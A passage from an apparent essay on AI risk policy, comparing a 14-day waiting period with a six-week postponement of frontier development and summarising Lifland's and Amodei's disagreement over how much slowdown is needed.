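These estimates make it possible to compare cost-effectiveness without knowing the probability of catastrophe. If the goal is to gain time, the 14-day waiting period could cost about five times as much as the six-week postponement and still cost less per day gained. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect of the postponement, so the true difference may be smaller.

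Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time developers need. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement because the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei expects the right choices to make the risks very small without a pause, though in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, a waiting period of a few months may reach the target, and a long pause would be wasteful. If Lifland is right, the waiting period would fall far short of the target, so its small burden is no reason to prefer it.
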